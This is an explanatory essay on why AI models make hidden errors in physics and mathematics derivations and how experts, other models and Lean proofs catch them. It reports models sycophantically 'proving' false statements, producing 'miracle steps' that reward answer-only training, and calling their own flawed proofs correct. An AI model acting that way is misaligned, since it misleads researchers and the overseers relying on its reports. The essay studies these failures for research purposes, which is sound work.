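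The accumulation of small slips explains lost signs, dropped factors and conventions that change halfway through a proof well, but it doesn't explain the answers to Martin Hairer's question in First Proof. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude both started from the same false premise, before any slips could accumulate.

### Steps missing from the literature

Physics papers often replace a step with a phrase such as "it is well known". A model trained on them may learn to write such phrases where a check is needed, without learning to do the check. This would explain why its proofs contain hidden simplifications, and why it sometimes works out every local piece of a proof and then merely asserts that the pieces fit together.

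When Liu and colleagues prepared their test problems, they found that the original versions from textbooks and courses often omitted necessary assumptions or left conventions implicit. They add that field theory offers far less checkable training material than mathematics or code. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to "many references" instead of doing a calculation, as one would expect from a model trained on texts with such omissions, but a single phrase is weak evidence of where a habit came from.

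Another experiment by Woodward and colleagues supports the premise that models pick up habits from their training text. They trained copies of the small model on correct solutions written by three larger ones. Training on solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B raised accuracy on the Easy set from 39.4% to 58.4%. Training on solutions by gpt-oss-120B, which were much shorter and seldom revisited a step, raised it only to 50.4%. The copy trained on the Qwen3-30B-A3B solutions wrote longer solutions and corrected itself 14 times per solution instead of 24.

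Yet the longest solutions, by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, gave the smallest improvement, to 47.3%, so writing out more steps is evidently not enough. Woodward and colleagues suspect that the best teacher was the one whose style was closest to the student's. To test directly whether omitted steps in training data cause hidden simplifications, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same derivations, with the missing steps restored for only one, and compare how often each copy makes such simplifications.

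Two observations give good reason to doubt that the literature is the main cause. In Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's audit, half of the proofs contained an unjustified premise without any telltale phrase. The physics literature also hardly changed between February and September 2026, while Anthropic's Opus models improved greatly on QFT-Bench. Later stages of training can apparently overcome much of whatever models learn from the literature.

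### Rewards for the final answer

One of those later stages is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and physics, the score usually depends only on the final answer, because software can check that easily. An unsound derivation with the right answer then gets the same score as a sound one, so training should reinforce both.

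This would explain both unsupported correct answers and shortcuts that work in most training problems, such as the four-dimensional gamma-matrix rule. Small models produce many correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the correct answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best experiment, reported in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained two copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on the same set of roughly 9,000 mathematics problems. One copy received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the other, a separate model graded the whole solution from 0 to 10, using a marking scheme written for that problem. Mang and colleagues then counted the flaws in solutions whose final answer was right.

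| Flaw behind a correct answer | Answer-only reward | Graded reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right result appears without a valid derivation (a "miracle step") | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| An operation is used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| An unproved assumption happens to hold | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| An error has no effect on the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

The first three rows roughly correspond to unsupported correct answers, borrowed formulas and hidden simplifications. Grading the reasoning reduced all three, but hidden simplifications fell the least. Harmless errors became more common, probably because the second copy wrote more detailed solutions and so had more chances to make them.

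The experiment's main weakness is its reliance on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores used to train the grading model, and judged the results. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found no bias toward either copy, but they acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from Gemini's ability rather than from grading the reasoning. The problems also came from competition mathematics, where marking schemes are easier to write than in research physics.

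### Can answer-only rewards improve reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that they can. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a sound derivation gives the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for an unsound one, and $s$ the share of attempts that are sound. The average reward is then

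$$\mu=s\alpha+(1-s)\beta .$$

A common training method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The average results for sound and unsound derivations are

$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

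If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, then $\alpha>\beta$, and training favors sound derivations even though the program never reads them. For example, if $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.3$ and $s=0.2$, the average reward is 0.42 and $\sigma$ is about 0.49, so a sound derivation scores $+0.97$ on average and an unsound one $-0.24$.

But $\beta = 0.3$ is an average over all unsound derivations, and some kinds reach the right answer much more often. A shortcut that is always right scores $(1-0.42)/0.49\approx+1.18$, which is higher than the average for sound derivations because those occasionally contain slips. Training would therefore reinforce that shortcut most strongly. A memorized answer is one such shortcut, and the gamma-matrix rule would be another if the training problems contained only convergent integrals.

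Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after answer-only training. They counted an attempt as successful only if another model judged the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. The trained version did better however many attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. This is compatible with Mang and colleagues' result, because answer-only rewards can improve reasoning compared with no reinforcement learning, and grading the reasoning can improve it further.

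### Training on graded proofs

Proofs often have no final answer to check, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a grader model to score whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and used its scores to train a proof-writing model. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the proof-writing model tended to call the proof correct even when the grader could easily find flaws.

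Shao and colleagues rewarded the model for accurately assessing its own proofs. The proof's score contributed 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment 24%. If the model rated a worthless proof as 0, it could therefore receive up to 0.24, but if it presented the same proof as perfect, it received nothing. The model that graded the proofs could also receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason, so the researchers added a third model to check whether the reported flaws existed.

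Shao and colleagues' finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This shows that training on graded proofs can work very well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because they compared the system with other companies' models and not with a copy trained only on final answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) makes that comparison and finds an advantage of about ten percentage points for rewarding individual steps, but it relies on single training runs of a very small model and only 45 test problems.

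Step-by-step grading can also cause errors. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this grading may reward fluent but incorrect reasoning, and combines it with a check of the final answer. For example, a grader that accepts the phrase "by a standard argument" would teach a model to use it.

### What training changed in a small field-theory model

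In their main experiment, Woodward and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct final answers to quantum field theory problems. They wrote more than 2,500 training problems and used about a thousand from the Easy set for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 54.1% on the Easy test problems and from 26.7% to 43.2% on the Medium ones, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on the Hard ones. On problems adapted from textbooks and courses, it rose from 8.8% to 14.4%. Training on another model's solutions raised accuracy on the adapted problems only to 10.1%, but it worked better than reinforcement learning on the Easy and Medium sets.

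A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then compared wrong attempts with the reference solutions and sorted the errors into four types.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Wrong physics facts, misread problems, contradictions of earlier results | $(\gamma^5)^2=-1$ instead of $1$ |
| Mathematical | Wrong algebra, signs, factors or integrals | $(2x-1)^2=x^2-2x+1$ |
| Logical | Invalid deductions, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions | An amplitude grows as $z^2$, but the conclusion has $z^{-2}$ |
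| Executional | Mistakes in turning the result into code | A coefficient of 1/4 becomes 1/3 |

For each training method, the analysis covered the 20 problems that had improved most, with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of wrong attempts from 1,378 to 480. The remaining wrong attempts averaged 0.37 major factual errors each, down from 0.59, while the rates of the other three error types stayed about the same. Training on another model's solutions had a similar but weaker effect on the mix of errors. Factual errors fell from 0.51 to 0.44 per wrong attempt, logical errors stayed near 0.3, and mathematical errors rose from 0.37 to 0.48.

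In the second experiment, training reduced major logical errors by about the same proportion as wrong attempts overall. Wrong attempts fell from 1,499 to 493, and major logical errors fell from about 420 to about 150, which is why the rate of logical errors per wrong attempt stayed steady.

Woodward and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the model's grasp of physics facts. That may be right, but their label for factual errors also includes misread problems and self-contradictions, so some of the improvement could be in careful reading. The label would also cover many question substitutions, while hidden simplifications would count as logical errors. The analysis covers only wrong attempts, so it provides no evidence on whether rewarding only the final answer encourages unsound reasoning behind right answers.

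The researchers also found that some problem statements specified conventions in a way that gave away the method. Correcting those statements lowered the trained model's accuracy on the Easy set from about 60% to 54%. Some apparent skill at calculation can therefore come from hints in the wording of the question.

### The pull of familiar formulas

Standard results appear far more often in a model's training data than unusual variants. A problem that changes one condition of a textbook exercise still looks almost exactly like the exercise, so the textbook continuation may remain the most probable one. This would explain why models borrow formulas from the standard case, return to default conventions, and answer a more usual question than the one posed.

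Kimi-K3's Noether charge is the clearest example. The model derived the right answer and then rescaled it to the familiar form, so lack of knowledge can't explain the error. In a similar case from Liu and colleagues' tests, a model used a normalization common in supersymmetric theories instead of the one defined in the problem.

How often this happens is less certain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 assigned the "strong-prior" label after seeing the wrong answers, and it was instructed to choose that label over "calculation error" when both seemed to fit. Liu and colleagues do not report having experts check these labels.

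Mang and colleagues tested whether a model can produce answers without a derivation. They had their small model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test. One of these tests was AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

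The correct answer was among the candidates 83% of the time for problems on which the model had earlier produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think memory is a likely reason but call the evidence correlational, since the model might also be good at narrowing down the possibilities.

A slightly altered problem is a better test of this explanation because the remembered answer is wrong. TheoPhysEval contains many such problems. Two weaker agents failed its black-hole problem as this explanation predicts, but GPT-6 Astra did well on TheoPhysEval even without web access. If the best systems also tend to fall back on familiar formulas, they usually overcome this tendency when the problem clearly states what has changed.

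### Agreement with the prompt

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user says or seems to want. A request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true. If it is false, a model that complies has to include an unjustified step or prove something else without saying so. Sycophancy would explain some of the cases in which a model hides a simplification or answers a different question. It could also explain results adjusted to match expectations, as in Matthew Schwartz's project with Claude.

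In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested whether models would "prove" 501 false statements. They had a model alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, and a medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked that the new versions were false but plausible. GPT-5 "proved" 28.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%.

A model might try to prove a false statement because it agrees too readily or because it can't tell that the statement is false. To separate the two, Petrov and colleagues asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each statement, and it tried in 97.7% of cases. They take this as clear evidence of sycophancy. The result shows that the model attempts almost any proof it is asked for, but not that it could have recognized the false statements by itself.

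Ability clearly matters too. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. A change in the prompt provides stronger evidence that the tendency to agree is a cause. When Petrov and colleagues added an instruction to check the statement first, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of accepting false statements fell by 34.4 percentage points, to about 36%, even though its mathematical ability was the same.

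Models can make this error even when the false claim doesn't come from a user. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a false theorem into the conversation as if the model had proposed it. GPT-5 was largely unaffected, but the weaker models accepted these theorems up to 15.6 points more often than those from a user. An agent that proposes a conjecture and then tries to prove it faces the same risk.

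*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) collects claims that recent research papers have refuted and asks models to prove them. A model scores 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for acknowledging that it has no proof or has changed the claim, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and 0 for presenting a proof of the original claim. Some models add an assumption and call it "standard", which both hides a simplification and changes the question.

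In the August 2026 round, GPT-6 Astra gave no false proofs in 168 responses. It identified the claim as false in 77 responses, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't prove the claim. The table compares five other models' October results on these false claims and on ordinary research questions with a definite answer.

| Model | Correct final answers | Score on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
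| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

A model that always declined to give a proof would score 66.7% on the false claims. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, which means that at least 40% of its responses scored 0 or 1. Yet it answered slightly more of the ordinary questions correctly than Opus 5.5. Models of similar mathematical ability therefore differ greatly in their tendency to accept false claims, and at least one leading model still had this tendency in late 2026.

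Models' tendency to agree with the prompt doesn't explain every false premise. Hairer's question, whether two measures were equivalent, didn't suggest an answer, but models still assumed the wrong one.

### Is the subject simply hard?

Models may fail at subtle steps simply because those steps are hard for everyone, in which case the errors need no special explanation. A formula that doesn't show its conditions can mislead a physicist as easily as a model, and specialists made mistakes in some of their own TheoPhysEval solutions. GPT-5's results offer some support, since it accepted more than twice as many false statements when the original problem was too hard for it.

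Difficulty alone can't explain why changing the reward removed 71% of the miracle steps in Mang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same starting model and the same problems throughout. Nor does it explain why models make errors in easy places, such as Kimi-K3's rescaled charge, or why Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5 differ on false claims. A fair comparison of people and models would require giving both the same problems and recording where each goes wrong, because similar error rates could hide different errors.

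Difficulty probably has more influence than training on where a model gets stuck, but less on what it writes next. In August, GPT-6 Astra still gave 13 wrong answers to Dekoninck and colleagues' ordinary research questions, but it presented all 13 as guesses.

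## How experts and other models find the errors

A model that marks its guesses saves its readers work, but someone still has to check the results it presents as certain. Physicists usually start by checking whether a result meets conditions that every correct answer must satisfy, rather than by rereading the algebra. This often takes only minutes.

| Check | Method | Typical error it exposes | Typical error it misses |
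|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and units | Compare the units of all terms | A missing mass or energy | A wrong sign or pure number |
| Limiting cases | Send a parameter to zero or infinity, where the answer is simpler | Wrong behavior at the extremes | A wrong term that vanishes in the limit |
| Symmetry | Apply a change that should leave the physics the same | A term missing from one of several related diagrams | A wrong factor common to all of them |
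| Scale independence | Vary the arbitrary reference scale | A logarithm with the wrong coefficient | A wrong constant |
| Known special case | Insert values for which the result is established | A borrowed formula that fails there | An error that vanishes at those values |
| Numerical evaluation | Put numbers into both sides of an equation, or simulate the system | A slip in the algebra | A wrong starting formula |
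| Second route | Derive the result by another method | A slip in one derivation | An assumption that both derivations share |

### Checking a mass formula

Kazakov's correction to a particle's mass is a convenient test case. Once the modified minimal scheme has removed the pole, the observable mass $M$ is, to first order in the coupling $\lambda$,

$$M^2=m^2\left[1+\frac{\lambda}{32\pi^2}\left(\log\frac{m^2}{\mu^2}-1\right)\right],$$

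where $m$ is the renormalized mass and $\mu$ the reference mass. The coupling is a pure number, so the logarithm must be one too. If someone had written $\log m^2$, the units would reveal the missing $\mu^2$. They would not reveal a 16 in place of the 32. Switching off the interaction doesn't help with that mistake either, because $M=m$ at $\lambda=0$ whatever the coefficient.

Scale independence is a stricter test. Doubling $\mu$ lowers the logarithm by $2\log2\approx1.39$, but the observable mass can't change, so $m^2$ has to rise to compensate. The pole determines separately how fast it rises:

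$$\mu\,\frac{dm^2}{d\mu}=\frac{\lambda m^2}{16\pi^2}.$$

The two effects cancel only if the coefficient of the logarithm is right. But the $-1$ does not depend on $\mu$, so any other constant in its place would also pass this check. The gamma-matrix shortcut loses constants of this kind, and exposing that error requires a symmetry check, the Ward identity.

### The Ising check in full

The level-2 Kac determinant is a good example of a known special case. It is

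$$2h\left(16h^2-10h+2hc+c\right),$$

and for the Ising model, with $c=1/2$, it has to vanish at $h=1/2$ and $h=1/16$. At these values, the bracket is

$$4-5+\tfrac12+\tfrac12=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac58+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac12=0 .$$

Llama-4-Maverick gave this formula, but its derivation had produced $28h^2+8h$ for the last entry of the matrix instead of $8h^2+4h$. At $h=1/2$ the correct entry is 4 and the wrong one is 11:

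$$\det\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac94&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=0,\qquad\det\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac94&3\\3&11\end{pmatrix}=15.75 .$$

The check immediately exposes the error if the reader applies it to the entry that the model derived, but the model's final answer passes the check. Intermediate results are therefore worth checking when the derivation matters as well as the answer.

Passing tests at only one value of $c$ is also limited evidence that a formula is correct. The incorrect formula $2h(16h^2-9h+c)$ agrees with the correct one at $c=1/2$, so it passes both Ising tests. For the tricritical Ising model, a closely related model with $c=7/10$, the correct formula gives the required zero at $h=1/10$, but the incorrect one gives $-0.008$. A formula with the wrong overall factor would pass all of these tests, because the factor doesn't move the zeros.

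### Two routes with a step in common

A second derivation can confirm the bracket without a determinant. A combination $L_{-2}|h\rangle-a\,L_{-1}^2|h\rangle$ has zero length, and zero overlap with every other state at its level, if both $L_1$ and $L_2$ turn it into zero. The Virasoro algebra converts these requirements into

$$3-a(4h+2)=0,\qquad 4h+\frac c2-6ha=0 .$$

Eliminating $a$ leaves $(4h+\tfrac c2)(4h+2)=18h$, which rearranges to $16h^2-10h+2hc+c=0$. This is the bracket from the determinant.

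The two routes are not fully independent, though, because both use the factor $4h+2$, which comes from applying $L_1$ to $L_{-1}^2|h\rangle$. If someone wrote $4h+1$ by mistake and used it in both, the results would still agree, but the formula would be wrong. The Ising check would expose the mistake, since at $h=1/2$ the left side would be 6.75 and the right side 9. Repeating a calculation with the same mistaken step, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of its research projects, doesn't provide this kind of check.

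### Why a substituted question passes

All of these checks test whether an answer has properties that it should have, but a correct answer to a similar question usually has them too. For example, if the problem defines the second state as $3L_{-1}^2|h\rangle$, the textbook formula is too small by a factor of nine. It still passes the Ising check and the second derivation, because the missing factor doesn't move the zeros.

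Hsu's condition for nonlinear quantum mechanics had the same advantage, since it reduces to the accepted rule for linear theories. Oppenheim exposed the difficulty by testing the condition on Weinberg's local theory, a case whose answer physicists already knew. Such a test requires someone to return to the question and look for cases with known answers.

Reviewers can be told which errors to look for. A grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) lists grounds for rejecting a proof, including applying a theorem without verifying its hypotheses and proving something other than what the problem asked.

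### Generate and verify

In Hsu's Generate-Verify procedure, one copy of a model proposes a derivation or research step, and a second copy, prompted to be skeptical, checks it. Hsu (2026), in *How useful is AI for research?*, compares this to explaining an idea to a colleague down the hall. He often uses several verifiers from different companies because different systems fail in different ways. According to The Decoder, he worked mainly with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds. He also suggests asking the verifier specific questions about earlier steps and requiring citations to technical papers.

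The exchange runs for a few rounds, and Kajuri describes agreement between the models as a sign that the idea is probably good. There is decent evidence for the approach in mathematics. Hsu cites a system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that ran several leading models in a loop of verification and correction. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the models alone typically solved one.

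Hsu's own paper shows a weakness of the procedure. A verifier mostly checks a derivation for faulty steps. The main derivation had none, but the question had already changed before the derivation reached the verifier. The models also missed the connection to Torre and Varadarajan's result, which a search for known obstacles might have found.

### When checkers share a blind spot

The value of extra checkers depends on whether they miss the same errors. If three models each miss 30% of errors, independently of one another, all three miss only 2.7%. If instead none of them can detect 20% of errors, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30%, but together they miss slightly more than 20%, and adding more such models can't bring that below 20%.

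Different models are likely to miss the same errors because they learn from much the same papers and textbooks, with the same omissions and standard formulas. Developers also train some models on solutions written by other models. Claude, GPT and Gemini all overlooked the leftover $\log4\pi$ in Matthew Schwartz's project, which he found by reading the calculation himself. Models from the same three families also failed to find the flaw in Hsu's paper without a hint. These are selected cases, so they don't show how strongly the models' failures are correlated.

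*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measured the overlap between the errors that different AI systems catch in psychology papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. All seven errors that none of them caught were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for theoretical physics, because a hidden simplification is also something missing from the page. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the gain from combining systems may come with many unfounded objections.

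Some researchers who use this method treat agreement cautiously. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) describes a proof about random rotations that took about three days of work with GPT-5.6 Sol and another day of repairs. Several agents attacked the argument and found counterexamples to some intermediate claims that were too strong. Claude Opus 5 then audited the proof twice. The paper says that a clean audit is evidence that justifies further checking but does not replace a human audit.

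### How many errors models find

The share of errors found depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested twelve reviewing systems. The mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation with impossible units. The table gives the share of mathematical errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines long.

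| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 45.2% |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 12 to 19 percentage points. With the short prompt, the models differ by much more than that, but with the detailed prompt, Claude and Gemini are too close to rank. A favorable report from Gemini with the short prompt was almost no evidence that the equations were right. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 91.1% of the mathematical errors.

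Zubeldia and colleagues also built Skepthical, a system that extracts a paper's main equations and tests them with computer algebra and dimensional analysis. Across all error types, it found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, more than any other system; GPT-5.5 found 61.3%. Most of its lead came from citation errors, because it retrieves and reads the cited papers. It found 73.8% of the mathematical errors, no more than GPT-5.5 found with one sentence of instructions. Skepthical runs partly on older models, so this comparison can't isolate the algebra software's contribution.

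The researchers also gave the systems unaltered copies of the papers to measure false alarms. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of false positives. Skepthical's mathematics module classified which of those objections were false, so this part of the measurement depends on one of the systems being tested.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because an edit to one line tends to contradict another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, objects that planted errors can be unnatural and uses a test built from corrections that mathematicians had made to their own preprints. The available results don't settle whether real errors are harder to find. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a single query per paper,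 found more than half of 29 known errors, mostly in papers that their authors had retracted. It found a smaller share of the planted errors in astrophysics, but the papers and instructions were different. Reviewers built on smaller or older models can be much weaker. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several such systems found 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers.

### Checking a proof in pieces

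A model that can write proofs may still grade them poorly. An advanced version of Gemini won a gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad but was only 50% accurate when grading Olympiad proofs, according to earlier work cited in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes having a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language, and then check the modules one at a time.

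In one example, an early lemma showed that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$, but a later step used it as though all non-zero members of $S$ had the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the lemma but not this stronger claim. A reader of a long proof may remember the lemma loosely and miss the change. The modular version of the proof puts the lemma's exact wording next to the step that uses it, and the checker rejected that step.

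On competition proofs, both this modular method and an ordinary judge model found around 90% of the faulty steps in eight runs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found clearly more errors in 100 research papers that their authors had later corrected. The procedure rejects a proof if any run finds a fault, so each extra run increases the chance of rejecting a sound proof. If each run wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, eight runs would reject 34% of them.

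Stating every premise is also the natural way to find a hidden one. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's premise detector missed half of the flawed proofs because it searched for telltale phrases. Models can now check for missing premises much more thoroughly. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers in this leading journal into exact statements, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for discrepancies. In seven papers, the models found a missing assumption without which the theorem was false. The journal's referees had let these omissions pass, though most of the assumptions were trivial and a specialist would probably have supplied them without noticing.

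Physicists have also begun to use models less formally to check their own work. Andreas Karch, for example, has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers each day. This use is promising because Karch knows the papers and can judge each comment quickly. But not every comment necessarily identifies an error, and it isn't clear from what he told Kagan-Kans how many of the comments were right. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.

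### A reported error that was not there

Human reviewers raise false alarms as well, and an audit of an OpenAI proof in August 2026 produced an instructive one. The proof is in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results by an internal model. It concerns games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players, who share entangled particles but can't communicate. Let $1-\varepsilon$ be their best chance of winning one round. If they play $n$ rounds at the same time and have to win them all, the obvious guess is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. But the players can coordinate their answers across rounds and sometimes do better. Henry Yuen had proved in 2016 that their chance falls at least as fast as a power of $n$. The new theorem shows that it falls exponentially, with a bound of

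$$\exp\left(-c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{13}}{\varepsilon+\log(|A||B|)}\,n\right),$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of possible answers and $c$ is a positive constant that is the same for every game.

An early lemma shows that if the players win all $n$ rounds too often, there is a small set $D$ of rounds such that, once they have won those, they win most of the others too. The proof builds $D$ one round at a time. Let $W_i$ mean winning round $i$, $\overline{W_i}$ losing it, and $W_D$ winning every round in $D$. The procedure continues as long as the average chance of losing a remaining round exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

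$$\frac1{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D}P\left(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D\right)>\delta .$$

The procedure then adds a round that the players lose with probability above $\delta$. Each addition multiplies the probability of $W_D$ by less than $1-\delta$. That probability cannot fall below the chance of winning all $n$ rounds, so the procedure has to stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, initially reported that this condition was reversed. The software that extracted their text from the PDF had dropped the bar over $W_i$. Without the bar, the procedure continues while the players are likely to win, which makes no sense. Their counterexample was valid for the formula as they read it. It has two rounds that the players always win or lose together, with a 95% chance of winning, and $\delta=0.1$. Under the misread condition, the procedure should continue because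 0.95 exceeds 0.1, but there is no round to add because the chance of losing each is only 0.05. The real procedure stops immediately.

On 25 August they withdrew the objection. The typeset page has the bar that was missing from the extracted text, and the lemma needed no repair. There was a clue in the extracted text, where the next line of the proof mentions choosing a round whose "conditional failure" is large. But a mismatch between two lines doesn't show whether the author or the software caused it. Models that read papers as extracted text can make the same mistake with any bar, hat or minus sign, so a reviewer should check an alleged error against the original page before reporting it.

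The revised audit also covers later parts of the proof. One danger was that conditioning on a rare event would introduce a huge factor, the inverse of that event's probability, but Sienicki and Sienicki found that it cancels. They also checked the final contradiction. The argument turns a strategy that wins all $n$ rounds too often into a strategy for a single round that wins with probability above

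$$1-\frac\varepsilon4-\frac\varepsilon4-\frac\varepsilon8=1-\frac{5\varepsilon}8,$$

which is more than the maximum of $1-\varepsilon$. They found no confirmed error, but they did not reconstruct every step.

### Cheap drafts and expensive readers

A model can now write a long derivation in less time than an expert needs to read one. Harvard University (2026) describes a physics problem that an internal OpenAI model solved in 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Checking can also take several rounds. For *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025), a proof in mathematical physics, the researchers had GPT-5 elaborate the steps, verified the details themselves, and either fixed the gaps or sent them back to the model until each proof was complete.

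Meanwhile, the number of papers is growing. *K2-Horizon* cites 284,486 new submissions to the main preprint server for physics and mathematics in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and a further 30% rise in the first nine months of 2026.

Automated checking can reduce experts' work but not eliminate it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that a checker flags 75% of the flawed drafts and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 165 drafts, and more than half of them (90) are false alarms. An expert who reads only the flagged drafts has about a sixth of the original work but misses 25 flawed drafts. That miss rate may be acceptable for sorting submissions, but not for checking a result on which other papers will depend.

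The way models write can make an expert's work harder. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) complains that the new proof explains standard setup at length, then introduces its most important idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. He says this would normally make him suspicious of a paper. He presumed the proof was correct because a Lean version supposedly existed, and thought he might need an afternoon to check the calculations. He expected to need longer to understand why anyone would have tried this approach, and an hour of asking ChatGPT questions had not helped much.

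## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Experts no longer have to follow a formal proof line by line, but they still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. These can be short even when the proof is long. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts the checked code at about 17 million lines. The hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean and concerns one function, which mathematicians have defined the same way since the nineteenth century.

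The claim that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is much harder to state. When OpenAI proved it in October 2026, reviewers struggled most to establish that the theorem was really about Yang–Mills theory.

### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language in which every object has a type. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) likens a type to a set. The number 2, for example, belongs to the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its elements are its proofs, so proving the statement means constructing an element. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

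An author defines the objects, states a theorem about them and supplies a proof. Authors rarely write the proof out in full and instead use short commands called tactics, which search for it or build it piece by piece. A small program called the kernel then checks that the finished proof has the right type. This check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so a model can guess thousands of times without making the result less reliable.

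### What the kernel rules out

A theorem with conditions is a function whose inputs include proofs of those conditions. The gamma-matrix rule that causes trouble in dimensional regularization would read

$$d=4\;\Longrightarrow\;\gamma^\mu\gamma^\nu\gamma_\mu=-2\gamma^\nu .$$

Within a formal proof, nobody can apply a theorem where its stated conditions fail. To use a rule that requires $d=4$, for example, an author has to give Lean a proof that $d=4$. No such proof exists in $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions, so the step fails. Leaving the condition out of the rule wouldn't help, because the author then couldn't prove the rule.

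Unproved premises are equally hard to hide in Lean. Several models' answers to Martin Hairer's question included the false premise that the phi-four measure in three dimensions is equivalent to the free field. A Lean author can't prove this premise, but could make it a hypothesis of the theorem, where readers would see it. The author could also write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, or declare the premise as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

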